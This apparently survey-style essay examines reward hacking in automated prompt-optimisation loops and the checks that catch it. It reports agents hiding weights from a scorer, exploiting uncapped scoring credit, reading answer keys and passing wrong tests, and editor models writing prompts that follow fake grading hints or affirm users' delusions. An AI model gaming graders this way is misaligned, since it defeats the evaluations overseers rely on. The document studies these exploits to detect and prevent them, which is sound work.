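| Emptied rubric | The parser filled in missing ratings | No |
| Deleted tax rules | The answer key contained a wrong label | No |
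| Copied answers | The runner could open the answer key | No |

Self-grading may have contributed to the copied vocabulary. The editor and judge came from the same model family, so they may have favoured the same terms. But an editor from any family could have learned the judge's preferences from its verdicts. Wahi did not repeat the search with an unrelated judge, so it is unclear whether the shared family contributed.

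*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a similar failure in a project that trained a model's weights. The model learned to add headings, bullet points, bold text and sections called "Key context", which led a GPT-4o judge to accept wrong answers to factual questions. Only 6.7% of the answers the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. The behaviour never came back after the team switched to a simpler judge. Changing the judge can therefore remove a particular weakness, although the new judge may have others.

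Scoring programs can be just as easy to exploit. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes agents that work on research problems and are scored by programs. Ganesan wrote these programs with the help of an AI assistant, and the agents exploited them four times, usually within one round. One problem was to build a neural network that adds ten-digit numbers using as few parameters as possible. After two and a half minutes, an agent reported a network with one parameter. It had rewritten four of the weights as constants in the code, where the scorer didn't count them.

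Another of Ganesan's tasks was to find dips in starlight that might indicate planets. The scorer gave extra credit for certain kinds of event with no maximum, and an agent submitted 240 dips of one kind and 39 of another. In eight of the 39 runs that beat their starting solution, some or all of the gain came from errors in a scorer that Ganesan later fixed. In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their notes or reports. Biddulph and Carroll test whether optimised prompts reveal hacks in a similar way.

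*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, of agents that repeatedly try to improve code. On a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the proxy score without improving performance on the real task, compared with 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithm problems. These agents edited code instead of prompts, so the percentages don't apply to prompt optimisation. But they suggest that false gains can be common when an optimisation loop relies on an automatic proxy score, whether or not a language model does the grading.

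### When one model writes and judges the same text

Self-grading can still add its own problem. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it, five times in all. The author, the judge and the human annotators all had the same written marking scheme. Three annotators scored each version without seeing its history.

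When GPT-3.5 both edited and judged the essays, its scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only the scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising from both the judge and the human annotators. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which was given one essay at a time and took no part in the editing, gave scores close to the human ones. Because both judges were the same model, a fixed bias towards its own writing can't explain the inflated scores.

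The inflation seems to have depended on how much history the author and judge shared. Pan and colleagues gave each role either one or three of the previous rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the difference between the judge's and human scores was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that an author and judge based on the same model make the same mistakes about quality, and that a shared history leads them towards text that both misjudge. They never paired two different models, so they couldn't test how much of the effect came from using the same one.

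GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem. Its scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are old and newer ones may behave differently, but the result is still a reason not to keep the editor and judge in one growing conversation. PrefPO, for example, uses separate calls for judging outputs and rewriting prompts.

A second study from 2024, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, looked at side effects. According to Pan, He and colleagues, a model in that study repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The grader may have measured engagement correctly, but it ignored toxicity, which users care about. The model's weights stayed fixed in both studies, so reward hacking did not require training.

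*COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for programs they were writing, and even recent models often changed their code to pass those tests. This resembles the deletion of the tax rules, except that here the models revised their answers instead of a prompt. Training on examples with incorrect tests reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) tested models on writing and coding tasks whose instructions contained a loophole. The models exploited it 50 to 70% of the time. Having them criticise and revise the instructions typically reduced this vulnerability by more than 90%. This approach suits a faulty written rubric, such as one that explicitly rewards a certain phrase, but it is less likely to help when the judge favours a phrase that its rubric never mentions.

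*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on a series of games that contained exploits, and let them remember earlier games. Three models, including GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often needed several games to discover an exploit. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never did. An accepted prompt edit can have a more lasting effect, because the runner receives the edited prompt with every later input, even in conversations with no memory of the search.

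*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends that graders examine records in external systems instead of an agent's own description of its work. The ticket company could check whether a refund reached the customer's account, since the wording of the reply can't change that.

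## Reading the finished prompt for signs of cheating

The ticket company can also check the prompt itself for reward hacking. The runner's weights are frozen, so the search can only change its behaviour through the prompt. If the loop has exploited the judge's tendency to overrate replies that quote company policy, the prompt should contain an instruction to quote policy, which a person can find and delete.

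Biddulph and Carroll compared this approach with the usual way of catching hacks in models trained by reinforcement learning. Training stores a strategy in weights that nobody can read, so researchers look for signs of hacking in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But a model can use a simple trick without writing about it, and each chain of thought covers only one input. Even if researchers find the trick there, that doesn't give them a way to remove it.

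### Three tasks that reward cheating

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with deliberate flaws in the grading:

- In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a fake grading script. The grader rewards the hinted answer on those questions and the right answer on the others.
- In a conversation task, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, for example that the new streetlights are there to watch them. Summaries of earlier conversations reveal whether the user trusts AI blindly. The grader rewards agreement with trusting users, but with sceptical users it rewards things like empathy and a realistic explanation.
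- In a word-chain task, the runner connects two words through set phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge reads the whole response, so the runner may lose points by admitting a flaw.

They ran GEPA with their small Qwen model as the runner and the three frontier models as editors. For comparison, they trained the same Qwen model on the same rewards. They also measured task quality with scores that leave out the deliberate flaw. For word chains, this score averages the validity of the chain with all commentary removed and whether the response contains genuine self-criticism.

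GPT-5 judged whether each prompt or chain of thought described the hack. Two people checked a sample of 120 decisions, including some about whether a response was a hack. The judges agreed with the two people 88% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time.

### How often the hack appears in the text

Prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the hack plainly. One quiz prompt told the runner to look for validation code and choose the answer it contained "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". The runner followed the hint on 98% of the hinted questions, with a proxy score of 0.90 and task quality of 0.38. A prompt for the conversation task divided users into believers and sceptics, and forbade the runner to express doubt to the believers.

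The contrast with trained models was greatest on word chains. When a model hacked frequently, its prompt described the hack in 93% of cases if the editor had been looking for hacks, compared with 1% for the trained models' reasoning.

The 93% needs a caveat, since most of the searches explicitly asked the editors for hacks. They included this request because the editors seemed reluctant to propose hacks unprompted, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to the editors' alignment training. Without the request, only one word-chain search led to frequent hacking, and its prompts described the hack in 32% of cases. A company wouldn't normally ask its editor to cheat, so the 32% is closer to its situation, although one search is very little evidence. On the quiz, prompts that often led to hacking described the hack about as often with the request as without it.

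The results also depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5 re-judged 500 prompts and 500 chains of thought that GPT-5 had judged, their verdicts differed on 4% of the prompts and 18% of the chains of thought. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that, on the conversation task, using Claude's verdicts would raise the share of hacks that the most frequent hackers describe in their reasoning from 45% to about 75%. Prompts would still have an advantage on that task, but a much smaller one.

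Most prompts that described a hack also caused it. Depending on the task, 78% to 87% of them led the runner to hack at least 40% of the time. Many of the exceptions came from quiz questions where the hint was a fake earlier answer. The prompt told the runner to repeat that answer, but a sentence in the user's message told it not to rely on the answer, and the runner did not consistently follow the prompt. In a test of one such prompt, deleting the sentence from the user's message raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

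The results also differed by editor. Biddulph and Carroll publish the highest-scoring prompt for each of the six kinds of hint and the other two tasks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote five of the eight, Claude 4.5 Opus three and GPT-5.2 none. These prompts are the best of many runs, so they are weak evidence about which editor finds exploits most easily, but their wording affects how easily a reviewer would notice the exploit. One of Gemini's prompts opens by calling the runner an engine for maximising a reward signal, which a reviewer would easily notice. One of Claude's tells the runner to extract the answer from a metadata tag, which could pass for an ordinary rule about data formats.

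### Deleting the hack

Biddulph and Carroll next had Gemini 3 Pro remove the hacking passages, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. They gave it a description of the hack and told it to leave everything else alone. On all three tasks the proxy score fell, task quality rose and the runner hacked less often. They also tried a generic description, which defined hacking as exploiting any flaw in the evaluation. The generic version worked about as well on the quiz and the conversation task, but not on word chains:

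| Word-chain prompts | Task quality | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| After the search | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Cleaned, with the hack described | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Cleaned, with a generic description | 0.412 | 43.4% |

A word-chain response counts as a hack if it lacks genuine self-criticism. Self-criticism also determines half of the quality score, so the other half, the validity of the chains, can be calculated from the table. Validity was about 0.25 before the specific cleaning and 0.23 after it. Removing the hack restored much of the self-criticism and did little harm to the chains.

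With the generic description, Gemini left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique" because its input did not include the users' messages, which asked for a critique. A reviewer who reads the prompt without knowing the task could make the same mistake.

A reviewer looking for one hack can miss another. Even after cleaning, one of the published word-chain prompts lets the runner use phrases like "the car" and calls them "acceptable and high-scoring". The task asks for set phrases whose meaning can't be worked out from the individual words, so this looks like a second exploit. The quality score may not reveal it, because the same model judges the chains using the same instructions.

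Deleting text can also have side effects. In one conversation prompt, Gemini removed the instructions for trusting users, so the instructions for sceptical users applied to everyone. The runner now has to reject any spiritual or existential idea, even if it does so compassionately, which would be a poor response to many sincere religious questions. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that their quality score is only a stand-in for what they would want in practice.

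Some cleaned prompts still encouraged hacking indirectly. One described the runner as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the runner copied the script's answer more often. Another told the runner to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the runner supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful reader to notice such lines. A reader would probably notice the mention of a grading script, but could easily take the instruction to use jargon as a matter of style.

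Deleting a hack from the prompt also leaves the grader unchanged, so the next search can find the same exploit. For word chains, a more lasting fix is to remove the commentary before the judge sees the response, as Biddulph and Carroll suggest. They also propose running a prompt search to find such flaws before using a grader for training.

### Shortening the prompt

An optimised prompt often contains instructions that do nothing, which makes the important ones harder to find. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro split each prompt into removable pieces and, in each of twenty rounds, propose five combinations of pieces to delete. They scored every shortened prompt on 100 validation examples and kept it unless another version was shorter and scored at least as well.

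The table shows four of the eight published examples. Each is the shortest version that kept at least 90% of the original's proxy score on the test set.

| Task | Original length (characters) | Shortened length | Original proxy score | Shortened proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, fake grading script | 742 | 208 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Quiz, supposedly leaked answer | 631 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Conversation | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
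| Word chains | 1,787 | 663 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Across all eight, the shortened prompts were between 28% and 54% of the original length. The hack usually survived, as expected, because the procedure keeps whatever raises the proxy score. On every task, prompts could lose more than half their length, keep at least 95% of the reward and still describe the hack at least as often.

But a shorter prompt isn't always clearer. The original prompt for leaked answers told the runner to use the leaked letter regardless of the right answer. The shortened one tells it to check for a leaked answer, then specifies only the reply format. The shortened prompt still scored 0.85, but a reader who hadn't seen the original might not recognise the hack. Similarly, *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found that deleting words from prompts made of worked examples could improve performance but left unnatural text.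 A reviewer should therefore use the short version as a guide to the original.

Shortening can also be useful for deployed prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions) for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The team had read records of real use and found instructions that contradicted each other, such as one to document code as appropriate and another to add no comments. However, an evaluation can only show that a line is unnecessary for the cases it covers, so a rule about a rare but serious kind of ticket may look useless on 100 validation tickets.

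### What a reader can miss

The hacks in these experiments were simple enough for the runner to carry out without reasoning. More complex exploits, such as those in coding tasks, often appear in a trained model's chain of thought, so Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to reveal more than the chain of thought in those cases. They also tested only one runner, and others might differ in how closely they follow the same instructions.

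A prompt doesn't need to mention something the runner already does. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the users' request for criticism was less forceful, and the runner rarely criticised itself regardless of the prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't need to discourage criticism. Similarly, if the ticket company's runner already quoted policy in nearly every reply, the search wouldn't need to add an instruction about it.

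A prompt without a hack is also weak evidence that the grader is sound. On two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did, so a prompt search may miss exploits that training would find. A finished prompt also doesn't show what the editor deleted. For instance, a reader would notice the contract checker's missing tax rules only by comparing the prompt with an earlier version.

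Wahi cautions that even a plainly worded instruction can have unexpected effects, partly because it can work differently on different inputs. The outputs therefore need to be reviewed as well as the text, and Wahi concludes that "inspection must be followed by behavioral evaluation".

Two incidents with deployed products support this. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 to make its answers shorter. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The line passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, this line had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

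The other incident involved xAI's chatbot, Grok. After it produced undesired responses on X in July 2025, the company tested Grok's instructions and identified the lines responsible, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). One of those lines, which few reviewers would have objected to on its own, told Grok to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

Asking the runner which lines matter won't solve the problem. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and found some skill but also systematic mistakes. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 used an explicit loop in two of five attempts to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. When the prompt also asked for three helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, it used a loop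 in all five. The model had predicted that the request would make no difference.

### Reviewing a prompt line by line

The ticket company could review its reply-writing prompt as follows:

1. Compare the finished prompt with the seed prompt, and mark every line that the search added, changed or deleted.
2. Read each line alongside the task description, some real tickets and the judge's rubric. Mark any line that mentions scores, requires fixed phrases, discourages the runner from admitting doubt, treats some customers differently or has no obvious purpose.
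3. Delete one marked line and run both versions of the prompt on the same tickets. Score the replies with the loop's judge, and have staff score a sample without knowing which prompt produced each reply.
4. Put the line back and repeat the test with the next one. Then delete groups of related lines together.
5. Read a sample of replies from the cleaned prompt to look for hacking that has survived the deletions, and test the whole prompt on tickets that nobody has used before.

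The two sets of scores in step 3 help to separate exploits from useful instructions:

| Judge's score after deletion | Staff's score after deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | The line exploits the judge |
| Falls | Falls | The line is useful |
| Stays the same or rises | Falls | The line helps in a way the judge misses |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The line is unnecessary, duplicates another or covers a rare case |

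If the company deleted "Always quote company policy", the judge's score would drop by about 0.29 and the staff's score would stay the same. Most differences will be much smaller and harder to measure. If a prompt has twenty lines that do nothing, testing each at the 5% level will produce one false finding on average, so it makes sense to repeat any surprising result on new tickets before acting on it.

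Testing twenty deletions on 200 tickets each takes 4,000 replies from the runner. With 500 tokens of input and 300 of output per reply, that would cost less than a dollar with GPT-4.1 nano. Staff time is much more expensive, so staff score only a sample of the replies for the marked lines.

Step 4 tests lines in groups because deleting one line at a time can hide the effect of duplicates. Suppose a ticket-sorting prompt contains the payment rule twice in different words. The runner gets 80% of tickets right with either version or both, and 70% with neither. Deleting either version alone changes nothing, so each looks useless, but deleting both lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

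*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of agents, where a duplicate can do a removed agent's work. A fairer measure is the Shapley value, which averages how much each part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. In the payment example, whichever version comes first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of 5.

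An exact calculation needs a score for every possible combination of lines, and a twenty-line prompt has more than a million. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on choosing passages to give a model, found that removing one item at a time was less accurate but a reasonable choice on a small budget. For a prompt of ordinary length, deleting single lines and then groups of lines on the same subject should catch most duplicates with little extra computation.

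## Checks that decide whether an edit is accepted

The ticket company doesn't have enough staff time to review every edit line by line, so most edits have to be accepted or rejected automatically. If the editor's model decides alone, the loop has the weaknesses of self-grading. If a single score decides, the loop can accept edits that raise the score only because of a mistake in how it is calculated. It is safer to combine several checks, including some that persuasive wording can't influence.

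### How PROCTOR divides the work

Wahi built PROCTOR in response to failures such as the emptied rubric and the leaked answers. It divides the loop among four components, all running on models from one family:

| Component | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Files, training results and the total held-out score | Run evaluations, apply edits and keep the records |
| Critic | The prompt and the failed training cases | Diagnose the cause, but not suggest wording |
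| Optimizer | The critic's diagnosis, but never the scoring code | Draft an edit, but not test or apply it |
| Teacher | The draft and the failures it should fix | Approve or reject the draft, but not change it |

Wahi split the editor's job between the critic and the optimizer because a single model may invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it has already chosen. Only the orchestrator has tools and a memory that lasts between rounds, so the other three can't open an answer key.

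Let $p$ be the current prompt and $p'$ the same prompt with the edit. $M(p')$ is 1 if the edit passes a set of mechanical checks, $T(p')$ is 1 if the teacher approves it, and $R$ is the share of training cases that the runner passes. The edit survives only if

$$M(p') = 1, \qquad T(p') = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(p') \ge R(p).$$

The orchestrator applies the edit once the first two conditions hold, then checks the third and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen. If a mechanical check fails, the orchestrator rejects the edit even if the teacher approved it.

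A rejected edit goes back to the optimizer with the reason. There are three such loops, each limited to three attempts:

- If a mechanical check fails, the optimizer revises the edit before the teacher sees it.
- If the teacher rejects the edit, the optimizer revises it in response to the feedback, and the new draft starts again from the mechanical checks.
- If the pass rate falls, the critic diagnoses the newly failed cases, and the optimizer tries to fix the original problem without causing the new ones. The teacher then sees both sets of failures, because it might otherwise reject a sound repair as irrelevant.

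After three failed attempts, the round ends and the orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

The third condition has two weaknesses. It uses the training cases, whose failures the critic has read, so an edit that memorises those cases will pass. It also accepts ties, so instructions that do nothing can pile up in the prompt.

To detect memorisation, PROCTOR's orchestrator issues an overfitting warning when the training score rises in a round but the held-out score stays the same or falls. Most of Wahi's holdouts had only four to eight cases, which makes the warning unreliable. Suppose an edit fixes 5% of all cases and breaks none. The chance that it fixes none of eight held-out cases is $0.95^8$, or 66%, so a real improvement of this size would usually trigger the warning.

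### Five layers of protection

PROCTOR's checks form five layers: a sandbox, separated roles, mechanical checks, a frozen holdout and canary cases. Over about fifty rounds, Wahi logged these rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the runner to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
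| The runner passed a case that no honest run can pass | 1 |

The last two events seem to be the incidents that prompted the checks. According to Wahi, the prototype's gate accepted the placeholder and a person found it later. That leaves eleven events as evidence of how the finished system performs.

The sandbox removes the runner's file tools and clears old results from its workspace, so the runner can't copy stored answers. It can't stop exploits that need only text, such as using words that the judge scores highly. Removing the tools can also change the behaviour under test. One prompt told the runner to read a reference file, and without file tools the runner kept trying until four cases timed out. The optimizer added an instruction at the end of the section to skip the file, which fixed two of the four. Moving the instruction to the top and stating that it took priority fixed the other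 two. If the deployed runner will have tools, a test without them also can't show how well it uses them.

Separating the roles prevents any one model from proposing, approving and applying a bad edit. It doesn't help if models from one family share a mistaken belief. Because role separation withholds access rather than rejecting edits, the log has no category for it.

The mechanical checks reject any edit that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions, or more than five if the critic has found that the prompt needs restructuring. They also search new text for phrases that tell the runner to use outside tools, and confirm that the software can still read the prompt and that the required output format hasn't changed. The format check was added after an edit made the runner return its findings as a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring program required a different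 structure and crashed.

These checks miss whatever their authors didn't anticipate, such as a new way of telling the runner to open a file. They can also reject edits for no good reason. PROCTOR's written guidance allowed the optimizer three examples per round, but the check allowed only one, and both rejections for too many examples are consistent with this mismatch.

Mechanical checks are useful because they take almost no compute, and every edit they reject saves a full test. In one run on 100 cases, testing the edit used about 45 million tokens, while the critic, optimizer and teacher together used about 15,000.

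The fourth layer is a holdout that the orchestrator sets aside once, before the search. The other components never see its cases, and the orchestrator reads only the total score. The holdout can reveal memorisation, but the orchestrator only raises a warning in response, so none of the logged rejections came from this layer.

On the largest suite, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi regards this as the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. But the holdout had 19 cases, so 10.5 points is a net gain of two cases. Even if the edit fixed two cases and broke none, both changes would go in the same direction half the time if each were equally likely to be a fix or a break.

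The fifth layer is the canary case, whose expected answer a run couldn't produce without access to the answer key. Wahi took the idea from the badly written contract case that exposed the leak. If a suite containing a canary gets a perfect score, an automated search for leaks runs before the loop accepts any result or edit. A canary can therefore expose a leak regardless of how the leak occurs. The ticket company could add a ticket whose answer-key entry is "queue 7Q", which doesn't exist. A runner that replies "queue 7Q" must have had access to the key. The company would have to keep this ticket out of the training set, because an editor that read the expected answer could write a rule to produce it.

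*ImpossibleBench* (2025) builds a whole benchmark on this principle. Its coding tasks have tests that an honest solution can't pass, and frontier models frequently cheated to pass them. But a canary detects only cheating on the canary itself, so it would miss a runner that looks up answers only for ordinary cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that coding agents also exploit tests on problems they could have solved honestly.

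### The teacher's mistakes

The teacher judges what a mechanical check can't, mainly whether a new rule will hold beyond the training cases. Banning specific names and numbers wouldn't work, because real policies contain them. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set. A rule about one customer's error code fails this test, but the ticket company's payment rule passes because the billing team handles failed payments whichever tickets the company tests.

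The teacher also rejects text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. New examples must describe an invented situation and state the principle behind the right answer, since an example without a principle can only teach the runner how to handle that one case.

The teacher approved all six edits that later lowered the pass rate. One of them lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This fits evidence that models are bad at predicting the damage an edit will do. Rewriting the teacher's marking scheme wouldn't give it the information it needs to predict that damage.

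Retries add another problem because the optimizer stays in the same conversation for all three attempts and accumulates the teacher's objections. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or the optimizer may have learned what this teacher accepts. Pan, He and colleagues found a similar problem when an essay's author and judge shared a long history. A team could check for this by recording the attempt on which each edit passed and comparing later test results. If edits that passed on the third attempt fail more often, a fresh teacher from another model family should review such edits.

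### Rewriting the judge's instructions

If a judge's mistakes mislead the search, one remedy is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this with the judge that rates codebases from 1 to 5, running six rounds on 54 codebases. The last column shows the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference rating.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
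| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved nothing. The last round changed only the order of the output. Because a language model writes its output from start to finish, the judge's reasons can affect the score only if they come first, and otherwise can only justify a score it has already given.

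The percentages make the result look more certain than it is. Round 6 matched the reference ratings on five more codebases than round 5 and three more than the original. Even if round 6 corrected five of round 5's ratings and spoiled none, five changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go the same way 6% of the time. A model also supplied most of the reference ratings.

Other evidence suggests the benefit of asking for an explanation depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their verdicts with judges that gave only verdicts. Leaving out the explanation generally made judges worse on easier comparisons, but a few of the strongest models did as well or slightly better without it on harder ones. Asking for reasons first takes so little effort that it's worth trying anyway.

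Rewriting a judge's instructions sometimes works. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) tuned the prompts of image-judging models against human labels, with OpenAI's o3 as editor. Their method turns each image into a description so that the editor can process more mistakes at once. It raised one Qwen judge's F1 score for identifying unsafe images from 0.65 to 0.80. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Nubank's judges also improved when GEPA rewrote their prompts. Wahi's plateau may therefore be due to the task, the labels or the particular edits.

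A loop that tunes a judge can itself overfit or exploit its score. One of Wahi's judge prompts matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 codebases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), a loop tuned the prompt for three models that first put each item in a band and then gave it an exact score. The fifth version reached a combined agreement score of 0.81, but 98% of its exact scores were the midpoint of the band. After the project added checks that penalised this, agreement fell and the share of scores away from the midpoint rose from about 10% to 56%.

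### Testing the judge against people

The overall rate of agreement can hide a dangerous judge. Suppose staff approve 85% of the ticket company's draft replies, the judge also approves 85%, and the two agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both gave their verdicts at random in the same proportions. Here $P_e$ is $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 0.745, so kappa is only 0.61. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of people averaged 0.80 on a task of grading answers. The ticket company should measure its own staff's agreement on the same replies, because *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that agreement between people varies widely from item to item.

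In this example, staff reject 15 of every 100 replies, and the judge approves 5 of those 15. The judge also rejects 5 replies that staff approve. When the judge decides whether to accept an edit, its false-pass rate of one third matters more than kappa, because a false pass can let a harmful edit through, while a false rejection only loses a good one.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) recommends setting a separate limit on false passes. To show that its false-pass rate is at most 5%, a judge has to correctly reject about 59 bad outputs in a row, because a judge with a 5% rate would reject them all with probability $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The 59 must be different cases, since repeated runs of one case tend to produce the same mistake.

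### Panels of different judges

A panel of judges from different companies should help if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of $\bar\phi = 0.391$. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

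$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2.$$

With this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

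Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the panel might do better on clearer ones. A panel is also practical because a team can't identify the best single judge without labels. But unanimous approval from nine judges is much weaker evidence than it appears.

A judge from another model family may be more useful as an outside check than as another vote. In *Autorubric* (2026), a loop improved an agent's instructions for writing reviews, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. GPT-5.4 Mini, which was not used in the loop, then scored newly written reviews. GPT-5.4 Mini's average score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so preferences particular to Gemini can't account for the whole gain.

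Wahi also proposes giving four prompts different jobs in judging code. An examiner lists facts, an advocate argues for a high score, a challenger argues for a low one, and an adjudicator decides. A confirmed serious memory leak would limit the robustness score to 2, however well the advocate argued. Wahi hasn't tested this design, and warns that debate can make a judge more confident without making it more accurate.

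### Building a metric from a few labels

Some teams have almost no labels for testing a judge. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop for this situation, Double Ratchet, which improves the metric as well as an agent's skills. The metric combines small detectors, each of which checks for one fault. For the ticket company's replies, one detector might check for a refund promised without a date. The loop adds, changes and removes detectors so that their combined verdict agrees with ten labelled examples. It also uses the consensus on unlabelled outputs, then audits the metric on other labelled examples that the search never reads.

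The audit is essential because ten examples are so few. Suppose a search tries 100 metrics, each with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors. Each has a 2.8% chance of matching all ten labels, so there is a 94% chance that at least one looks perfect.

Zhang and colleagues tested the loop on writing code, database queries and reports. They compared it with the same skill loop guided by correct answers or by the best available rubric. On held-out tasks, the skills developed with the evolved metric achieved 88 to 110% of the comparison loop's improvement. When they removed the safeguards around the labelled examples, the metric no longer distinguished anything.

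The safeguards did not prevent every exploit. On the report task, the evolved skills satisfied the rubric without producing better reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. A task-aware judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. That judge was also a model, so its preference is weaker evidence than the results on code, where programs can test the answers.

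The loop must also not accept a change to the metric merely because it raises the runner's score. *DecoEvo* points out that a loop that selects rubrics this way can appear to make progress by making the rubric easier to satisfy. In Double Ratchet, the labelled examples guard against this because they don't change with the runner.

### How strict the gate should be

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) describes an acceptance rule as four choices: how much the average score must improve, how far the score for any category of task may fall, what level to compare each category with, and which examples to use. Most loops check only whether the average went up.

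When a prompt goes through many edits, it matters what each edit is compared with. Suppose the ticket company compares each edit with the current prompt and allows accuracy on account tickets to fall by up to 3 points. Five accepted edits could then lower accuracy by 15 points. Comparing every edit with the first released prompt limits the total measured loss to 3 points. Comparing with the best accuracy reached so far is stricter and also protects later gains. *OpenJarvis* (2026) lets other categories fall by at most 1% per edit, but compares them with the current version, so small losses can still add up.

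Hamm and Zhang tested these rules with Qwen3-4B as both editor and runner, on six categories of arithmetic and geometry problems. With no check on individual categories, 13 of 30 runs at some point accepted a prompt that scored more than 20 points below the original in one category, even though average accuracy had risen in all 13. None of the 30 runs with a fixed comparison level accepted such a prompt, but comparing with the starting level reduced the average gain by about 6 points.

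Later edits had repaired all 13 losses by the end of the search. Checking the categories on every edit therefore matters most for a company that deploys each accepted prompt, while one that releases only the final prompt can check them once.

How much an edit must raise the score to be accepted depends on how noisy the test is. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports that a loop which kept any edit with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run when no real improvement was available. In another of the paper's experiments, which started from a prompt with little room to improve, a loop with no minimum gain accepted 120 edits, and 54 of them brought no improvement.

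PACE tests each edit with a betting game that starts with a stake of 1 unit. It runs the old and new prompts on the same tickets and ignores any ticket that both get right or both get wrong. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the new prompt is right and by 0.5 when only the old prompt is right, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it.

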